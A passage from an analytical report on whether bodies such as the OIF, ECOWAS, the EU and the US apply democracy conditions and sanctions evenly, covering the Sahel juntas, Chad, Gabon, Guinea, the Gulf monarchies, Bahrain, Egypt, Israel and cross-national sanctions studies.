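| Guinea | 5 September 2021 | Suspension after 11 days, fully lifted in September 2024 |
| Burkina Faso | 24 January 2022 | Suspension after 15 days |
| Niger | 26 July 2023 | Suspension after 146 days |
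| Gabon | 30 August 2023 | No suspension |

The complaint is strongest for Chad. In July 2021, a month after suspending Mali for the second time, the OIF deplored a break in Chad's constitutional order but, like the African Union before it, did not suspend the country. OIF's *Résolution sur le Tchad* (2021) cited "exceptional circumstances", because the army needed to stay united against rebels attacking from Libya. It also honoured the late president's role in the fight against terrorism in the Sahel. The OIF had suspended Mali even though its army was also fighting jihadists.

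Gabon's treatment is easier to defend. OIF's *Résolution sur le Gabon* (2024) confirmed that the coup was a "rupture of democracy" but noted that it had been bloodless. It also noted that the new rulers had appointed a civilian prime minister and set a two-year timetable with broad domestic consent. They held a presidential election in April 2025, ahead of schedule. Niger's junta, by contrast, had dissolved the country's institutions, kept Bazoum in detention and offered no electoral calendar.

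The OIF also gave Niger much more time than it had given Mali or Burkina Faso. According to OIF's *Relevé des décisions* (2024), the record of the meeting at which it suspended Niger in December 2023, the junta had given few signs of a quick return to constitutional order. By then the OIF had become more patient with coup governments in general. It had suspended Mali and Burkina Faso within about two weeks of their coups, which left their officers little time to earn the leniency that Gabon's later received.

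Guinea's readmission is harder to judge. The OIF lifted the suspension shortly before its October 2024 summit in France, although Guinea did not vote on a new constitution until September 2025 or elect a president until that December. Caroline Roussy of IRIS, a French research institute, accepts that the comparison with the three Sahel states looks valid on the surface, but argues that Guinea's constitutional process set it apart. Mali, however, already had a new constitution when Guinea was readmitted, so the constitutional process does not fully explain why Guinea was treated differently.

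The OIF had found fault with its own procedure before the three states left. In June 2024 it created a mechanism for regularly reviewing suspended members, which OIF (2024) said was meant to fill the "political silence" between a suspension and its reconsideration. Clear criteria and regular reviews would have made the decision on Guinea easier to defend.

Mali was therefore right that the OIF had applied its rule unevenly, but it is less clear that French interests were the reason. France hosts the organisation, is one of its main funders and sits on the council that decides suspensions. Chad hosted French bases until it asked France to withdraw them in 2024. But Roussy warns against assuming that the OIF's leaders take orders from the French government, and the OIF's resolutions do not show which governments pressed for leniency.

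### Did double standards drive the departures?

The charge of selective sanctions was more prominent when the three states left the OIF than when they left ECOWAS. When they announced their withdrawal from ECOWAS in January 2024, they complained mainly about the severity of its sanctions, foreign influence and a lack of help against jihadists. ECOWAS had penalised all of its members that had coups, including Guinea. Niger could complain that only it had been threatened with invasion, but that is a different grievance from seeing an equally guilty state go unpunished.

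Unequal treatment does not seem to have been the main reason the three states left ECOWAS and the OIF. On those grounds they had more reason to leave the African Union, which had suspended all three and spared Chad, yet they did not leave it when they left the other two. Guinea had the same reason to resent Chad's treatment, and both ECOWAS and the OIF had penalised it, but it stayed in both. In July 2025 its foreign minister thanked the OIF for supporting its transition.

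ECOWAS's threat to invade explains the defence pact well, because the three governments signed it within seven weeks of the ultimatum. The threat explains their withdrawal less well, because they announced it almost six months after the deadline passed without an attack. Still, the threat left lasting bitterness. According to Chatham House's *Navigating a path beyond regional division is essential for West Africa's security* (2025), Sahelian leaders contrasted the threat with what they saw as the bloc's meagre help against jihadists.

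That complaint about security predates the sanctions on Niger. In *La CEDEAO face au retrait des États du Sahel central* (2026), the Burkinabè political scientist Sampala Balima argues that the exit was more than a reaction to sanctions, because the three governments had gradually concluded that the burdens of membership outweighed its contribution to their security. They also used the language of sovereignty to build support at home.

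The break with France explains more of the exit from the OIF. By March 2025 all three governments had expelled French troops, and Antil treats the OIF exit as part of this wider break. Eight days after Mali and Burkina Faso announced their exit, Niger replaced French with Hausa as its official language. Despite their hostility to France, the juntas kept the CFA franc, a legacy of French rule. They stayed in the West African monetary union that uses it, even though the union had also refused to recognise Niger's junta.

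Support from Russia made leaving less risky. Russian forces help protect the three governments, according to IRIS, and the juntas have also turned to China, Turkey and Iran for arms and investment. These partners do not demand elections. Their support helps explain why the juntas could risk leaving, but does not by itself explain why they wanted to.

The juntas wanted to stay in power, which gave them a reason to leave ECOWAS. Gilles Yabi, director of the West African think tank WATHI, says they mainly wanted to free themselves from outside constraints on the transition. In WATHI's *Quel avenir pour la CEDEAO après le retrait du Burkina Faso* (2025), he also calls the breadth of the economic sanctions one of ECOWAS's most serious mistakes and doubts that they were legal. ECOWAS may therefore have handled the sanctions badly without being the main cause of the withdrawal.

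The three governments' later actions support Yabi's view. *Modalités d'engagement avec les transitions sahéliennes* (Koné and Zahar, 2026) reports that in 2025 each extended its military leader's mandate without holding elections. The new terms last five years and are renewable. Niger and Mali also dissolved their political parties that year, and Burkina Faso followed in January 2026. Leaving ECOWAS freed the juntas from recurring deadlines and the threat of further sanctions. They did not need to leave to stay in office, though, because they had already resisted its election demands as members.

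Unequal treatment was therefore at most a contributing cause. It mattered more as a public justification, which was persuasive because it was partly true. Alassane Ouattara of Côte d'Ivoire and Faure Gnassingbé of Togo were among the presidents who adopted the sanctions on Niger. Roussy cites both countries as examples of "constitutional coups", in which civilian leaders change the rules to stay in power, and asks why the OIF does not debate such cases. Soldiers who had just overthrown an elected president could point to these presidents without having to defend their own record.

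Antil finds the complaint about sovereignty odd, since the three states had ratified the rules that the OIF was applying. That is a good answer to the claim that any suspension violates sovereignty, but it does not address the claim that the OIF should have applied the same rules to Chad.

Public opinion is hard to gauge because the juntas punish dissent. Koné and Zahar believe that the military governments at first had broad popular support because of anger over insecurity and corruption, but they cannot tell how much remains. Chatham House concludes that ECOWAS's sanctions alienated people across the region by raising the cost of living. These judgements, which are not survey results, suggest that hardship angered people more directly than leniency towards Chad did. WATHI found that civil society in the three countries reacted little to the withdrawal, often because it was drawn to the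 juntas' talk of sovereignty.

### Renewed contact without elections

ECOWAS estimated in 2024 that the three states' withdrawal could halt projects worth more than $500 million. The three had made up 17.4 percent of the bloc's population and 10 percent of its economy. Both sides have tried to limit the damage. Shared arrangements for food security, electricity and gas continued after the exit, and the juntas sought to keep free movement for their citizens. In March 2025 Niger asked Nigeria for help with a severe fuel shortage.

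Chatham House recommends offering the three states incentives to return, since punishment did not change their behavior, but warns against readmitting them unconditionally, which could lead plotters elsewhere to conclude that a coup has no lasting consequences. The OIF's *Relevé des décisions* (2025) also proposes maintaining ties, by appointing a mediator to stay in touch with the three governments and continuing existing projects that benefit civilians.

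The United States has moved further, although Section 7008 still applied to all three countries in September 2025. In February 2026 Washington announced that Nick Checker, head of the State Department's Africa bureau, would visit Mali. Koné and Zahar report that the announcement promised respect for Mali's sovereignty and stressed shared security and economic interests. A diplomatic visit does not breach Section 7008, but Mali had made no move towards elections, so what Washington wanted from the country better explains the warmer relations.

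The EU ended its training mission for the Malian army in May 2024, but by June 2026 it had decided to re-engage with the three governments on food security, the protection of civilians and counterterrorism. It had practical reasons to do so. Jihadists had attacked Niamey's airport in January and besieged Bamako, Mali's capital, in April. The military governments have also restricted foreign aid groups, which makes it difficult to help the population without dealing with the state. Koné and Zahar consider direct cooperation realistic, but warn that it could help the juntas consolidate their power.

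## The Gulf monarchies and the European Union's democracy clause

Niger, Mali and Burkina Faso lost aid because soldiers had overthrown their governments. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain and Oman, the six monarchies of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC), are largely safe from such penalties because they have no elected leader for soldiers to depose. Section 7008 did not apply even when Kuwait's emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years.

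A clause whose condition applies at all times could cover such governments. The European Union includes one, the essential elements clause, in most of its broad agreements with other countries. But the EU can avoid applying the clause to a partner without breaching any rule. It can keep an old agreement that lacks the clause, as it has with the Gulf states, or sign an agreement that contains the clause and then leave it unused, as it has with Egypt.

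### How the clause works

The clause consists of two provisions, usually at opposite ends of an agreement. Article 2 of the EU's association agreement with Israel is a standard example of the first. It requires relations to be based on "respect for human rights and democratic principles" and makes this "an essential element" of the agreement (Cîrlig, 2025, *Review of the EU-Israel Association Agreement*, European Parliament briefing). The second provision, Article 79 of the same agreement, allows either side to take "appropriate measures" if the other fails to meet its obligations.

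These measures range from halting one form of cooperation to suspending the whole agreement. Except in urgent cases, the complaining side must first present its evidence to a joint council of ministers and seek a solution both sides can accept. It must also give priority to the measures that least disrupt the agreement.

Neither provision defines democratic principles or specifies how serious a breach must be. According to Moberg's *The Condition of Conditionality*, a legal study of the clause's first two decades, the parties deliberately left these concepts open. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published its fullest interpretation of the clause in 1998, saying that opening consultations would depend on "a political assessment of each given case". It never referred to this interpretation when proposing to use the clause.

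The EU is therefore usually within its rights when it declines to act. Moberg thinks its discretion is narrower than it looks, because the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 1996 that development policy must be adapted to respect for human rights. On a strict reading, the EU would break its own law by aiding a government that violates human rights. He accepts that this reading is largely theoretical. His more practical argument, about legitimacy, is that a union that ranks human rights among its highest priorities invites suspicion of hidden motives whenever it ignores a violation.

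Voting rules also affect the outcome. Suspending an entire association agreement requires all member states to agree, so a single government can block it. Suspending trade benefits or research cooperation requires only a qualified majority, 55 percent of member states representing 65 percent of the EU's population.

### Consultations with African, Caribbean and Pacific states

The EU has used the clause almost entirely against the African, Caribbean and Pacific (ACP) states. It added the clause to its aid and trade convention with them in 1996 and kept it in the Cotonou Agreement of 2000, which governed relations until a successor replaced it in 2024.

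Article 96 of Cotonou set out the procedure, which the Council of the EU's *Article 96* reproduces. After trying ordinary political dialogue, the EU would invite the other government to consultations on remedying the breach. These had to begin within 30 days of the invitation and could last no more than 120 days. If they failed, or if the government refused to attend, the EU could take measures proportional to the violation. It had to lift them once the reasons for them no longer existed.

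Moberg found 23 cases between 1996 and 2014, involving 13 states.

| Main reason for using the clause | Countries and years |
|---|---|
| Coup or other undemocratic change of regime (14 cases) | Niger 1996 and 1999, Guinea-Bissau 1999, 2003 and 2011, Comoros 1999, Fiji 2000 and 2007, Côte d'Ivoire 2000, Central African Republic 2003, Mauritania 2005 and 2008, Guinea 2009, Madagascar 2009 |
| Flawed elections or declining democracy (6 cases) | Togo 1998 and 2004, Haiti 2000, Côte d'Ivoire 2001, Guinea 2004, Niger 2009 |
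| Broader human rights violations (3 cases) | Liberia 2001 and 2003, Zimbabwe 2001 |

Cîrlig notes that some of these cases went no further than consultations, while in others the EU cut development aid or ended some forms of cooperation. Published totals differ because analysts count different things. Cîrlig counts about 17 uses of Article 96 since 2000, while the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, counts 26 times the EU took similar action over human rights breaches.

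The EU's democracy clause sets a standing condition, but in practice the EU has mostly applied it as if it covered only coups. A Gulf monarchy that accepted the clause might therefore avoid consultations, provided it became no less democratic after signing.

Even among ACP states, the EU did not always use the clause. Moberg cites research by Johanne Døhlie Saltnes that identified six coups in the same period after which the EU did not use it, and eleven other occasions when it could have. These omissions may have had various causes, but they show that the EU did not apply the clause automatically to poor countries.

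By 2014 the EU could call more than 140 states to consultations under such clauses, but it had done so only with ACP states. Zamfir (2019), in *Human rights in EU trade agreements*, found that the EU had never used the clause to suspend trade preferences under any trade agreement. In June 2025 Cîrlig still found no case in which a breach of the clause had led the parties to suspend or terminate an agreement.

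Favouritism is not the only possible explanation for this. The EU gave ACP governments large amounts of aid, which it could withhold without disrupting its own companies' trade. Since 1999 it has also needed only a qualified majority to call an ACP state to consultations. It used the clause twice before that change and three times in 1999.

Bargaining power also affects which states accept the clause. Australia refused it in 1996–97, and the two sides settled for a political declaration instead of a partnership agreement. According to a summary by Parltrack, a site that follows the European Parliament's work, a decade later the clause was in more than 50 agreements covering over 120 countries, but agreements with developed countries often lacked it. The European Parliament (2006) called for the clause to apply without discrimination between states "or between their levels of development".

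### The Gulf agreement and the new trade talks

The EU's predecessor signed a cooperation agreement with the Gulf Cooperation Council in 1988, before essential elements clauses became standard practice in 1992. The agreement has no such clause. EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, lists it as still in force (*Cooperation Agreement*, 1989). Thirty years later, an arrangement between the EU and Oman still called it the "fundamental pillar" of cooperation between the two blocs (EEAS, *Cooperation Arrangement*, 2018).

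The agreement lacked the clause at first because of its age, but that does not explain why the EU has never replaced the agreement. The EU tried to obtain a clause through free trade negotiations, which began in 1990. Ten years later, Agence Europe's *EU/GCC Joint Cooperation Council to discuss cooperation on Monday* (2000) reported that progress was very slow. Gulf governments regarded a human rights clause as interference in their internal affairs, but the two sides also disagreed about European tariffs on Gulf petrochemicals and aluminium and the Gulf states' right to tax their exports. Export duties were still a major obstacle when the GCC suspended the talks in December 2008.

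The democracy clause made a trade agreement harder to reach but was probably not what finally prevented one. The EU had at least asked rich and useful partners to accept the condition it imposed on poorer ones. The Gulf states kept their 1988 agreement with the EU, so their refusal lost them none of their existing benefits.

In 2025 the EU stopped waiting for a trade deal with the whole Gulf bloc and opened talks with the UAE alone. According to *UAE emerges as key partner* (Al Qaydi, 2026), Luigi Di Maio, the EU's special representative for the Gulf, described this as part of a wider strategy for the region. The EU is also negotiating or planning strategic partnership agreements with the individual Gulf states, and it launched negotiations with the UAE in December 2025. *JOINT EU-UAE STATEMENT ON THE LAUNCH OF THE SPA NEGOTIATIONS* (UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) describes the UAE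 agreement as the institutional basis for all cooperation between the two sides.

A clause is more likely to appear in the partnership agreement. According to Bartels's *Assessment of the implementation of the human rights clause*, the EU's policy since 2009 has been to put the clause in a broad framework agreement and apply it to more specialised agreements with the same country. For the UAE, the wording that links the agreements will therefore matter as much as the statement of principles. Without that link, the EU could find the UAE in breach of the partnership agreement and still be unable to withdraw trade benefits. The two sides were still negotiating the text in autumn 2026.

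European officials wanted a quick trade deal with the UAE. In February 2026, politicians and analysts on both sides expected that a deal could be announced before the end of the year (Rose, 2026, *Europeans hope for 'swift' UAE free trade deal*). After conflict broke out in the region, the EU's ambassador said the conflict had made the EU "even more serious" about an agreement (EEAS, *Regional conflict has not derailed EU-UAE trade talks, envoy says*). By September, the negotiators still disagreed on energy, sustainable development and digital trade.

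The European Parliament, which has to approve the trade agreement, may be less accommodating. In 2006 it declared that it would no longer approve agreements without a human rights and democracy clause. Kroet (2026), in *EU-UAE trade talks progress slowly as lawmakers raise human rights concerns*, reported that its members had warned that the UAE's record could make approval difficult. In October, Human Rights Watch's *Letter to the EU ahead of 2026 EU-GCC summit* (2026) urged EU leaders to make concrete requests on human and labour rights at that month's summit in Riyadh and in the bilateral negotiations.

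For comparison, the EU suspended trade talks with the Philippines in 2017 over killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's "war on drugs". It resumed them in 2024, after he left office, and reached a substantial agreement in September 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU and Philippines reach breakthrough on trade agreement amid human rights criticism* (2026). The proposed association agreement with Syria will also carry human rights conditions, according to Agence Europe's *European foreign ministers agree to advance EU-Syria Association Agreement* (2026). If the EU accepts weaker conditions from the UAE than from war-damaged Syria, the most plausible reason will be the UAE's greater bargaining power.

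### Bahrain in 2011

Bahrain is an island kingdom with a Sunni royal family and a Shia majority. Voters elect the lower house of parliament, but the king appoints the upper house and the prime minister. In February 2011 tens of thousands of people demonstrated for a more representative government. Police killed four of them while clearing a protest camp in the capital, Manama, on 17 February. In mid-March Saudi Arabia and the UAE sent troops and police to support the monarchy. The king declared a state of emergency, and security forces cleared the camp again.

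In November 2011, an independent commission appointed by the king reported nearly 3,000 arrests and 35 deaths connected with the unrest. The dead included five security personnel and five people who died under torture. The government had blamed Iran for the protests, but the commission found no evidence that Iran had directed them.

Bahrain hosted the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet, which patrols the Gulf and the approaches to the Strait of Hormuz. Since 2002 it had been a major non-NATO ally, a legal status that gives a country easier access to American military equipment. The crackdown did not trigger Section 7008.

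The United States nevertheless imposed a limited penalty. In September 2011 the Pentagon told Congress that it planned to sell Bahrain 44 armoured vehicles and several hundred anti-tank missiles for $53 million. After members of Congress objected, the State Department agreed in October to wait for the commission's report. In May 2012 it released equipment for external defence, such as patrol boats and parts for fighter jets, but still withheld the armoured vehicles, the missiles and items that police could use against crowds.

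Officials withheld the equipment most likely to be used in repression and released what protected the country and the fleet, which suggests real concern for Bahrainis. They were also careful not to endanger the base, and they did not publicly threaten to move it.

The State Department lifted its remaining holds on security assistance to Bahrain's armed forces in June 2015. It said that Bahrain had made meaningful progress on reform but acknowledged that the human rights situation was still inadequate. Two weeks earlier, a court had sentenced Ali Salman, the leader of the largest opposition party, to four years in prison. The department also cited Bahrain's cooperation in the air campaign against the Islamic State group.

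American officials did act for almost four years, but the base helps explain why their action was limited and why it ended before Bahrain had made the political changes they wanted. The Obama administration later tied a sale of fighter jets to improvements in human rights. The Trump administration dropped that condition in 2017, the year after Bahrain dissolved Salman's party.

The EU condemned the violence in Bahrain, called for dialogue and sent an envoy, but imposed no sanctions. Some member states acted on their own. Britain revoked 44 export licences, and France stopped exporting crowd-control equipment. In December 2014, Britain agreed to set up its own permanent naval base in Bahrain.

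The missing clause cannot fully explain this restraint. The EU's 1977 agreement with Syria also lacked one, yet the EU partially suspended it in 2011 by citing the United Nations Charter, as Cîrlig notes. But the Syrian government had killed more than 2,000 people by then, so the two crackdowns were not equally grave.

Belarus is a better comparison. After a fraudulent election in December 2010, its police beat protesters and arrested more than 600, with no reported deaths. On 31 January 2011 the EU imposed travel bans and asset freezes on more than 150 Belarusian officials. It did not do the same to Bahraini officials after a deadlier crackdown a few weeks later, although such sanctions do not require a democracy clause. Unlike Bahrain, Belarus borders the EU and had just held an election that its government could be accused of stealing, but neither difference justifies penalising Belarusian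 officials for repression while sparing their Bahraini counterparts. Bahrain's importance to Gulf security and to its Saudi protectors is a more convincing explanation.

### American alliances after 2011

The United States has since formalised its ties with other Gulf monarchies. President Joe Biden made Qatar a major non-NATO ally in March 2022, after it helped with the evacuation of Afghanistan. In September 2024 he recognised the UAE as a "major defense partner", a status only India had held before. In October 2025 Trump promised by executive order that the United States would treat an armed attack on Qatar as a threat to its own security. The next month he announced that Saudi Arabia would become a major non-NATO ally.

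None of these decisions breached a democracy clause. The president must notify Congress before naming a major non-NATO ally but does not have to show that the country is democratic. The status also does not include a promise of military defence, which is why Qatar valued the separate order. Critics can object to the alliances or to the absence of a democratic test, but the officials who granted the alliances did not ignore a rule. The same is true where Gulf states have joined American-led coalitions on artificial intelligence that set no democratic condition.

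### Egypt and Israel, partners bound by the clause

An opinion article in Euractiv (2026) points out that Egypt's association agreement with the EU, in force since 2004, includes the same democracy clause (Article 2) as Israel's. When the army deposed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013, the EU said that the military should stay out of politics, but it did not call the event a coup or open the procedure for a breach of Article 2.

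After the killings of 14 August, EU foreign ministers agreed to suspend export licences for equipment that could be used for internal repression and to review their aid. They continued assistance to civil society and to the poorest Egyptians. The arms decision left enforcement to individual governments and did not prevent France from selling Egypt fighter jets in 2015.

The EU had treated Mauritania differently five years earlier. Soldiers deposed the country's elected president on 6 August 2008, and the Commission proposed consultations on 2 September. When the talks failed, the EU froze much of its cooperation in April 2009. Mauritania had some value to the EU, which paid for access to its rich fishing grounds, but it mattered far less than Egypt.

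The difference was partly due to the agreements. Article 96 set out a timetable, and a qualified majority could start the process, whereas Egypt's agreement gave the EU more discretion. The mass protests against Morsi also made Egypt's case more contentious. But EU governments could have raised the case in their joint council with Egypt without suspending anything, and the protests were a reason to do so. The EU applied similar commitments unequally, and the best explanation is Egypt's value in trade, migration and regional security.

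Egypt's position grew stronger as it became more useful to the EU. In March 2024 the EU offered it €7.4 billion, made up of €5 billion in loans, €1.8 billion in investment and €600 million in grants, including €200 million for managing migration. Egypt had war on its border in Gaza, was losing Suez Canal income because of attacks on ships in the Red Sea, and was short of foreign currency. European leaders feared that a collapse would harm more than 100 million people and cause many to leave.

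The loans had their own political condition, which required Egypt to keep taking "concrete and credible steps" towards democratic mechanisms, the rule of law and human rights. This lowered the standard from respecting democratic principles to moving towards them. The Commission judged that Egypt qualified even though President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi had won re-election in December 2023 without a serious challenger. The EU paid the first €1 billion through an urgent procedure that did not require Parliament's approval. Parliament and the member states approved the other €4 billion in 2025. The fear of economic collapse was a good reason to lend, but it did not oblige the EU to accept such weak evidence of political progress.

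The EU came closest to penalising a major partner under the clause in its dispute with Israel over the war in Gaza. In May 2025 the Netherlands, backed by 17 member states, obtained a review of Israel's compliance with Article 2, citing its blockade of humanitarian aid. The review found that Israel had "likely" breached its obligations, according to JURIST's *EU declines to suspend Israel trade agreement despite international pleas* (2026). In July foreign ministers considered ten options, from a ban on trade with Israeli settlements to full suspension, but none had enough support, according to Amnesty International. In September the Commission proposed suspending trade concessions, which would have added about €227 million a year in duties on Israeli exports. Spain, Ireland and Slovenia pressed for suspension of the agreement in April 2026, but Germany and Italy blocked it. Ministers again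 failed to agree on sanctions in June but asked the Commission for proposals on trade with the occupied territories, according to Murray's *EU foreign ministers fail to agree sanctions against Israel over Gaza genocide* (2026). A citizens' petition for full suspension then gathered 1,117,104 valid signatures, and the Commission must answer it by 12 May 2027, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EU to review petition to suspend Israel agreement*. According to Euractiv's article, the EU has singled Israel out while ignoring Arab partners with the same clause. This is a fair criticism of the EU's silence about Egypt, but it justifies reviewing more partners rather than disregarding the findings on Israel.

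### Is the EU right to hold back?

Defenders of the EU's approach see the clause mainly as a basis for discussion. Zamfir describes it as more than a means of suspending trade in a crisis, because it commits both sides to principles that diplomats can raise. According to an account of EU practice published by the European Ombudsman, the EU prefers to choose its response to breaches case by case, from technical assistance to stronger measures.

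Engagement can give diplomats access that others lack. In July 2013, the EU's foreign policy chief, Catherine Ashton, became the first foreign official to meet Morsi in detention. But her mediation did not prevent the killings two weeks later, and access in an emergency does not explain why the EU left the clause unused for the next decade.

The Gulf states have held talks on human rights without being bound by a democracy clause. The EU and the UAE have held at least 13 formal dialogues. After the thirteenth, they agreed to cooperate on digital and labour rights, human trafficking and women's role in peace and security, according to the EEAS's *13th Human Rights Dialogue with the EU takes place in Abu Dhabi*. Progress on these subjects could help many people, especially migrant workers, without requiring the UAE to tolerate political opposition. In July 2024 an Abu Dhabi court sentenced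 43 government critics and activists to life in prison after a mass trial. The dialogues may have achieved something in private, but there is little public evidence that they have made the UAE more democratic.

The EU has not applied quiet persuasion consistently to similar governments. Amnesty International's *Defending Defenders* (2019) found that the EU had strongly supported Chinese human rights defenders in public but had not done the same for Saudi ones. Commercial value alone cannot explain this, because China is a much larger trading partner than Saudi Arabia. Amnesty cited the state of relations with each country as one factor.

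The argument that the EU lacks leverage is more persuasive for the Gulf. Its monarchies do not depend on European aid, and since 2014 they have been too wealthy to qualify for the reduced tariffs that the EU gives developing countries. The EU has no trade agreement with them, so it has few special benefits to withdraw. *European Sanctions Reconsidered* (Guijarro Usobiaga, 2015) found that highly authoritarian rulers also tend to resist EU sanctions.

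This argument is much weaker for Egypt, which urgently needed European loans in 2024. It is also weaker for the Gulf when the EU is negotiating a new agreement. Trade in goods between the EU and the UAE was worth €55.6 billion in 2024, according to the EEAS, and the EU can still make its signature conditional on a strong clause. The UAE has alternatives and might walk away, as Australia did. But the EU will find it harder to obtain such a clause after it has granted the trade benefits.

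Finally, defenders argue that isolating a country can harm the people trying to reform it. This can be a good reason to keep universities, charities and businesses in contact, but the EU can use the clause without cutting those ties. *Burundi*, a statement by the human rights federation FIDH, describes how the EU stopped sending money through state institutions after unsuccessful consultations with the country in 2016, and directed its aid to the population and civil society instead. The EU could likewise suspend an official meeting or a loan to Egypt's government while continuing to fund schools.

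Clearer rules would make the EU's restraint in enforcing the clause easier to defend. In *The effectiveness of human rights clauses in EU trade agreements*, Van Elsuwege and De Coninck propose agreeing standards before an agreement is signed, reporting regularly on compliance, and creating a dedicated complaints channel. Bartels recommends benchmarks for each country. The EU could then still choose dialogue as the best response to a breach by Egypt or the UAE, but it would first have to acknowledge the breach.

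## What studies of many countries find

Among the states that Western governments and the African Union (AU) needed, Egypt, Chad and Bahrain escaped penalties that other states received for similar breaches, but Thailand and Niger did not. A few well-known cases cannot show which outcome is more common, partly because people pay most attention to the ones that look unfair. Political scientists have therefore compared how governments and organisations treated many countries over several decades.

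Most of this research is about democratic sanctions, those whose stated aims include improving democracy or human rights in the target state. Researchers count these sanctions whether or not a democracy clause required them. The results can show a general tendency to spare useful states, but they seldom show whether officials ignored a particular rule.

### Western sanctions on weak autocracies

In the working paper *Are All Dictators Equal?*, von Soest and Wahman (2013) asked which authoritarian states the United States and the European Union sanctioned between 1990 and 2010. They classed a sanction as democratic if official documents or statements demanded, for example, new elections, a changed constitution, the return of an elected leader or the protection of human rights. A sanction with several aims counted if at least one concerned democracy or human rights.

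The researchers treated a country as authoritarian if it scored below 7.5 on a ten-point scale that combined two established democracy ratings, Freedom House and Polity. This gave them about 2,080 country-years (one country in one year). The United States had democratic sanctions in place in 267 of these and the EU in 167. The two often disagreed about whom to penalise, since the United States was sanctioning the same country in only 62 percent of the EU's cases.

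Von Soest and Wahman then used logistic models, which estimate the probability of an event from several characteristics at once. Such a model multiplies each characteristic by an estimated weight, adds the results, and converts the total, z, into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). The models can therefore estimate how poverty affects the chance of sanctions among equally undemocratic countries. Because sanctions usually last for years, the models also accounted for whether a country had been under sanctions the year before.

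| Characteristic of the authoritarian state | US democratic sanctions | EU democratic sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| Low or falling level of democracy | More likely | More likely |
| More organisations shared with the enforcer | More likely | More likely |
| Low income per person | More likely | No clear effect |
| High inflation | More likely | No clear effect |
| More protests, strikes and riots | No clear effect | More likely |
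| Oil production | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Exports to the enforcer | No clear effect | No clear effect |

Governments responded to the state of democracy. A low or falling level of democracy had no clear effect on sanctions with other aims, such as fighting terrorism, which suggests that sanctions meant to promote democracy were more than a pretext for other policies.

Moving from the lowest to the highest inflation in the sample raised the probability of American sanctions by 60 percentage points, but this figure depends on a few collapsing economies. A more ordinary difference of one standard deviation raised the probability by only about 0.1 points. An ordinary difference in income per person changed it by 1.6 points, which is modest, although few countries come under new sanctions in any one year. The size of the effect of protests on EU sanctions is uncertain because the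 paper gives the largest possible change as 2.5 points in its text and 59 in its table.

Von Soest and Wahman concluded that Western leaders choose vulnerable targets. Voters and campaigners criticise leaders who ignore repression, but sanctions that fail make leaders look incompetent. A poor government facing unrest is therefore an attractive target, because it is more likely to give way and the enforcer loses little by imposing sanctions. Niger in 1996 is among the cases their explanation fits best. Income there was about $200 per person, France provided almost half the state budget, and a general strike had just halted the country when a colonel seized power. The EU suspended all development cooperation except humanitarian aid.

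Officials may penalise poor, vulnerable states because pressure is more likely to restore democracy there, which is a defensible reason. They may also do so because they lose nothing by it, which would mean that richer offenders escape because of their value. Researchers cannot use income per person to distinguish between these motives.

Authoritarian states that shared more political, economic and security organisations with the United States or the EU were more likely to face democratic sanctions, which complicates the claim that Western governments spare friendly states. In another set of models, states that received more American aid also faced American sanctions more often. Von Soest and Wahman argue that such states have more to lose if the United States or the EU withdraws its support, and that Western leaders would face more criticism at home for ignoring abuses by official partners.

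### Coups, fraudulent elections and closeness to the West

Von Soest and Wahman revised their analysis for *Not all dictators are equal*, a 2015 article in the *Journal of Peace Research*. In the working paper, they had measured yearly changes in democracy scores and stressed the target's weakness. For the article, they added specific triggers, such as coups and fraudulent elections, and looked more closely at each government's relations with the West.

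Coups were the strongest trigger of Western sanctions. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, von Soest and Wahman wrote that ousting a democratically elected leader raised the probability of a Western sanction in a given year by 50 percentage points. Fraudulent elections raised it by less.

Their strongest results on relations with the West were that authoritarian states with more foreign investment, or with foreign policies closer to those of the West, were significantly less likely to face democratic sanctions. For example, the West imposed sanctions after Zimbabwe's fraudulent 2002 election but not after Hosni Mubarak's lopsided victories in Egypt.

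This does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding on shared organisations, because shared membership is a poor measure of whether two governments are friendly. It shows that they deal with each other regularly, and perhaps that one has leverage over the other. Venezuela and the United States, for example, both belonged to the Organization of American States, but they were longtime adversaries when the United States sanctioned Venezuelan officials over human rights in late 2014.

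The article also found that poverty, weak ties to the world economy and disagreement with the West mattered most after weaker triggers, such as disputed elections. Officials find it hard to deny that a coup has happened, but they have more discretion over how to treat a disputed election, and they seem to use it to spare their partners. The regional organisations that Donno studied were also less likely to act on electoral misconduct in geopolitically important states, and election observers' reports influenced the kind of penalty.

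### How an even rule can spare valued monarchies

The lack of Western sanctions on Saudi Arabia and Qatar does not in itself prove favouritism, because neither country had a widely publicised coup.

Suppose ten authoritarian states have just had coups and ten others are stable autocracies. A foreign government values three of the coup states and seven of the stable ones, which are mostly monarchies with oil or military bases. The government penalises every coup and nothing else.

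| | Valued states penalised | Other states penalised |
|---|---|---|
| After coups | 3 of 3 | 7 of 7 |
| Stable autocracies | 0 of 7 | 0 of 3 |
| All twenty states | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The foreign government ignored how much it valued each state when deciding which to punish. Seven of the ten valued states escaped punishment, and only three of the others did, because fewer valued states had coups. A critic who looked only at the bottom row would wrongly conclude that the government favours the states it values.

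To detect favour in enforcement, a researcher has to compare strategically valued states with other states that committed the same breach. If a foreign government penalised only one of three valued states that had coups, but all seven of the others, the difference would be evidence of favour. The evidence would be weak, because with only three valued states, a single decision changes their penalty rate by 33 percentage points.

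Even this comparison cannot show whether the rule itself was written to favour certain states. The table would look the same if a government had chosen to penalise only coups in order to protect friendly monarchies. Critics of such a rule need evidence of why the government chose that trigger, or an argument that ongoing repression deserves a penalty too.

### Allies and former colonies

In *Discriminatory coercion*, Schneider, Weber and Invernizzi (2025) studied all economic sanctions by the EU and the United States from 1989 to 2015, including those over wars and nuclear programmes. Of the 5,077 country-years studied for each enforcer, American sanctions were in place in 901 and EU sanctions in 438. They scored the severity of each sanction by rating its cost to the enforcer and to the target from 1 to 6 and multiplying the two. A visa ban scored 1, and major trade sanctions scored 25.

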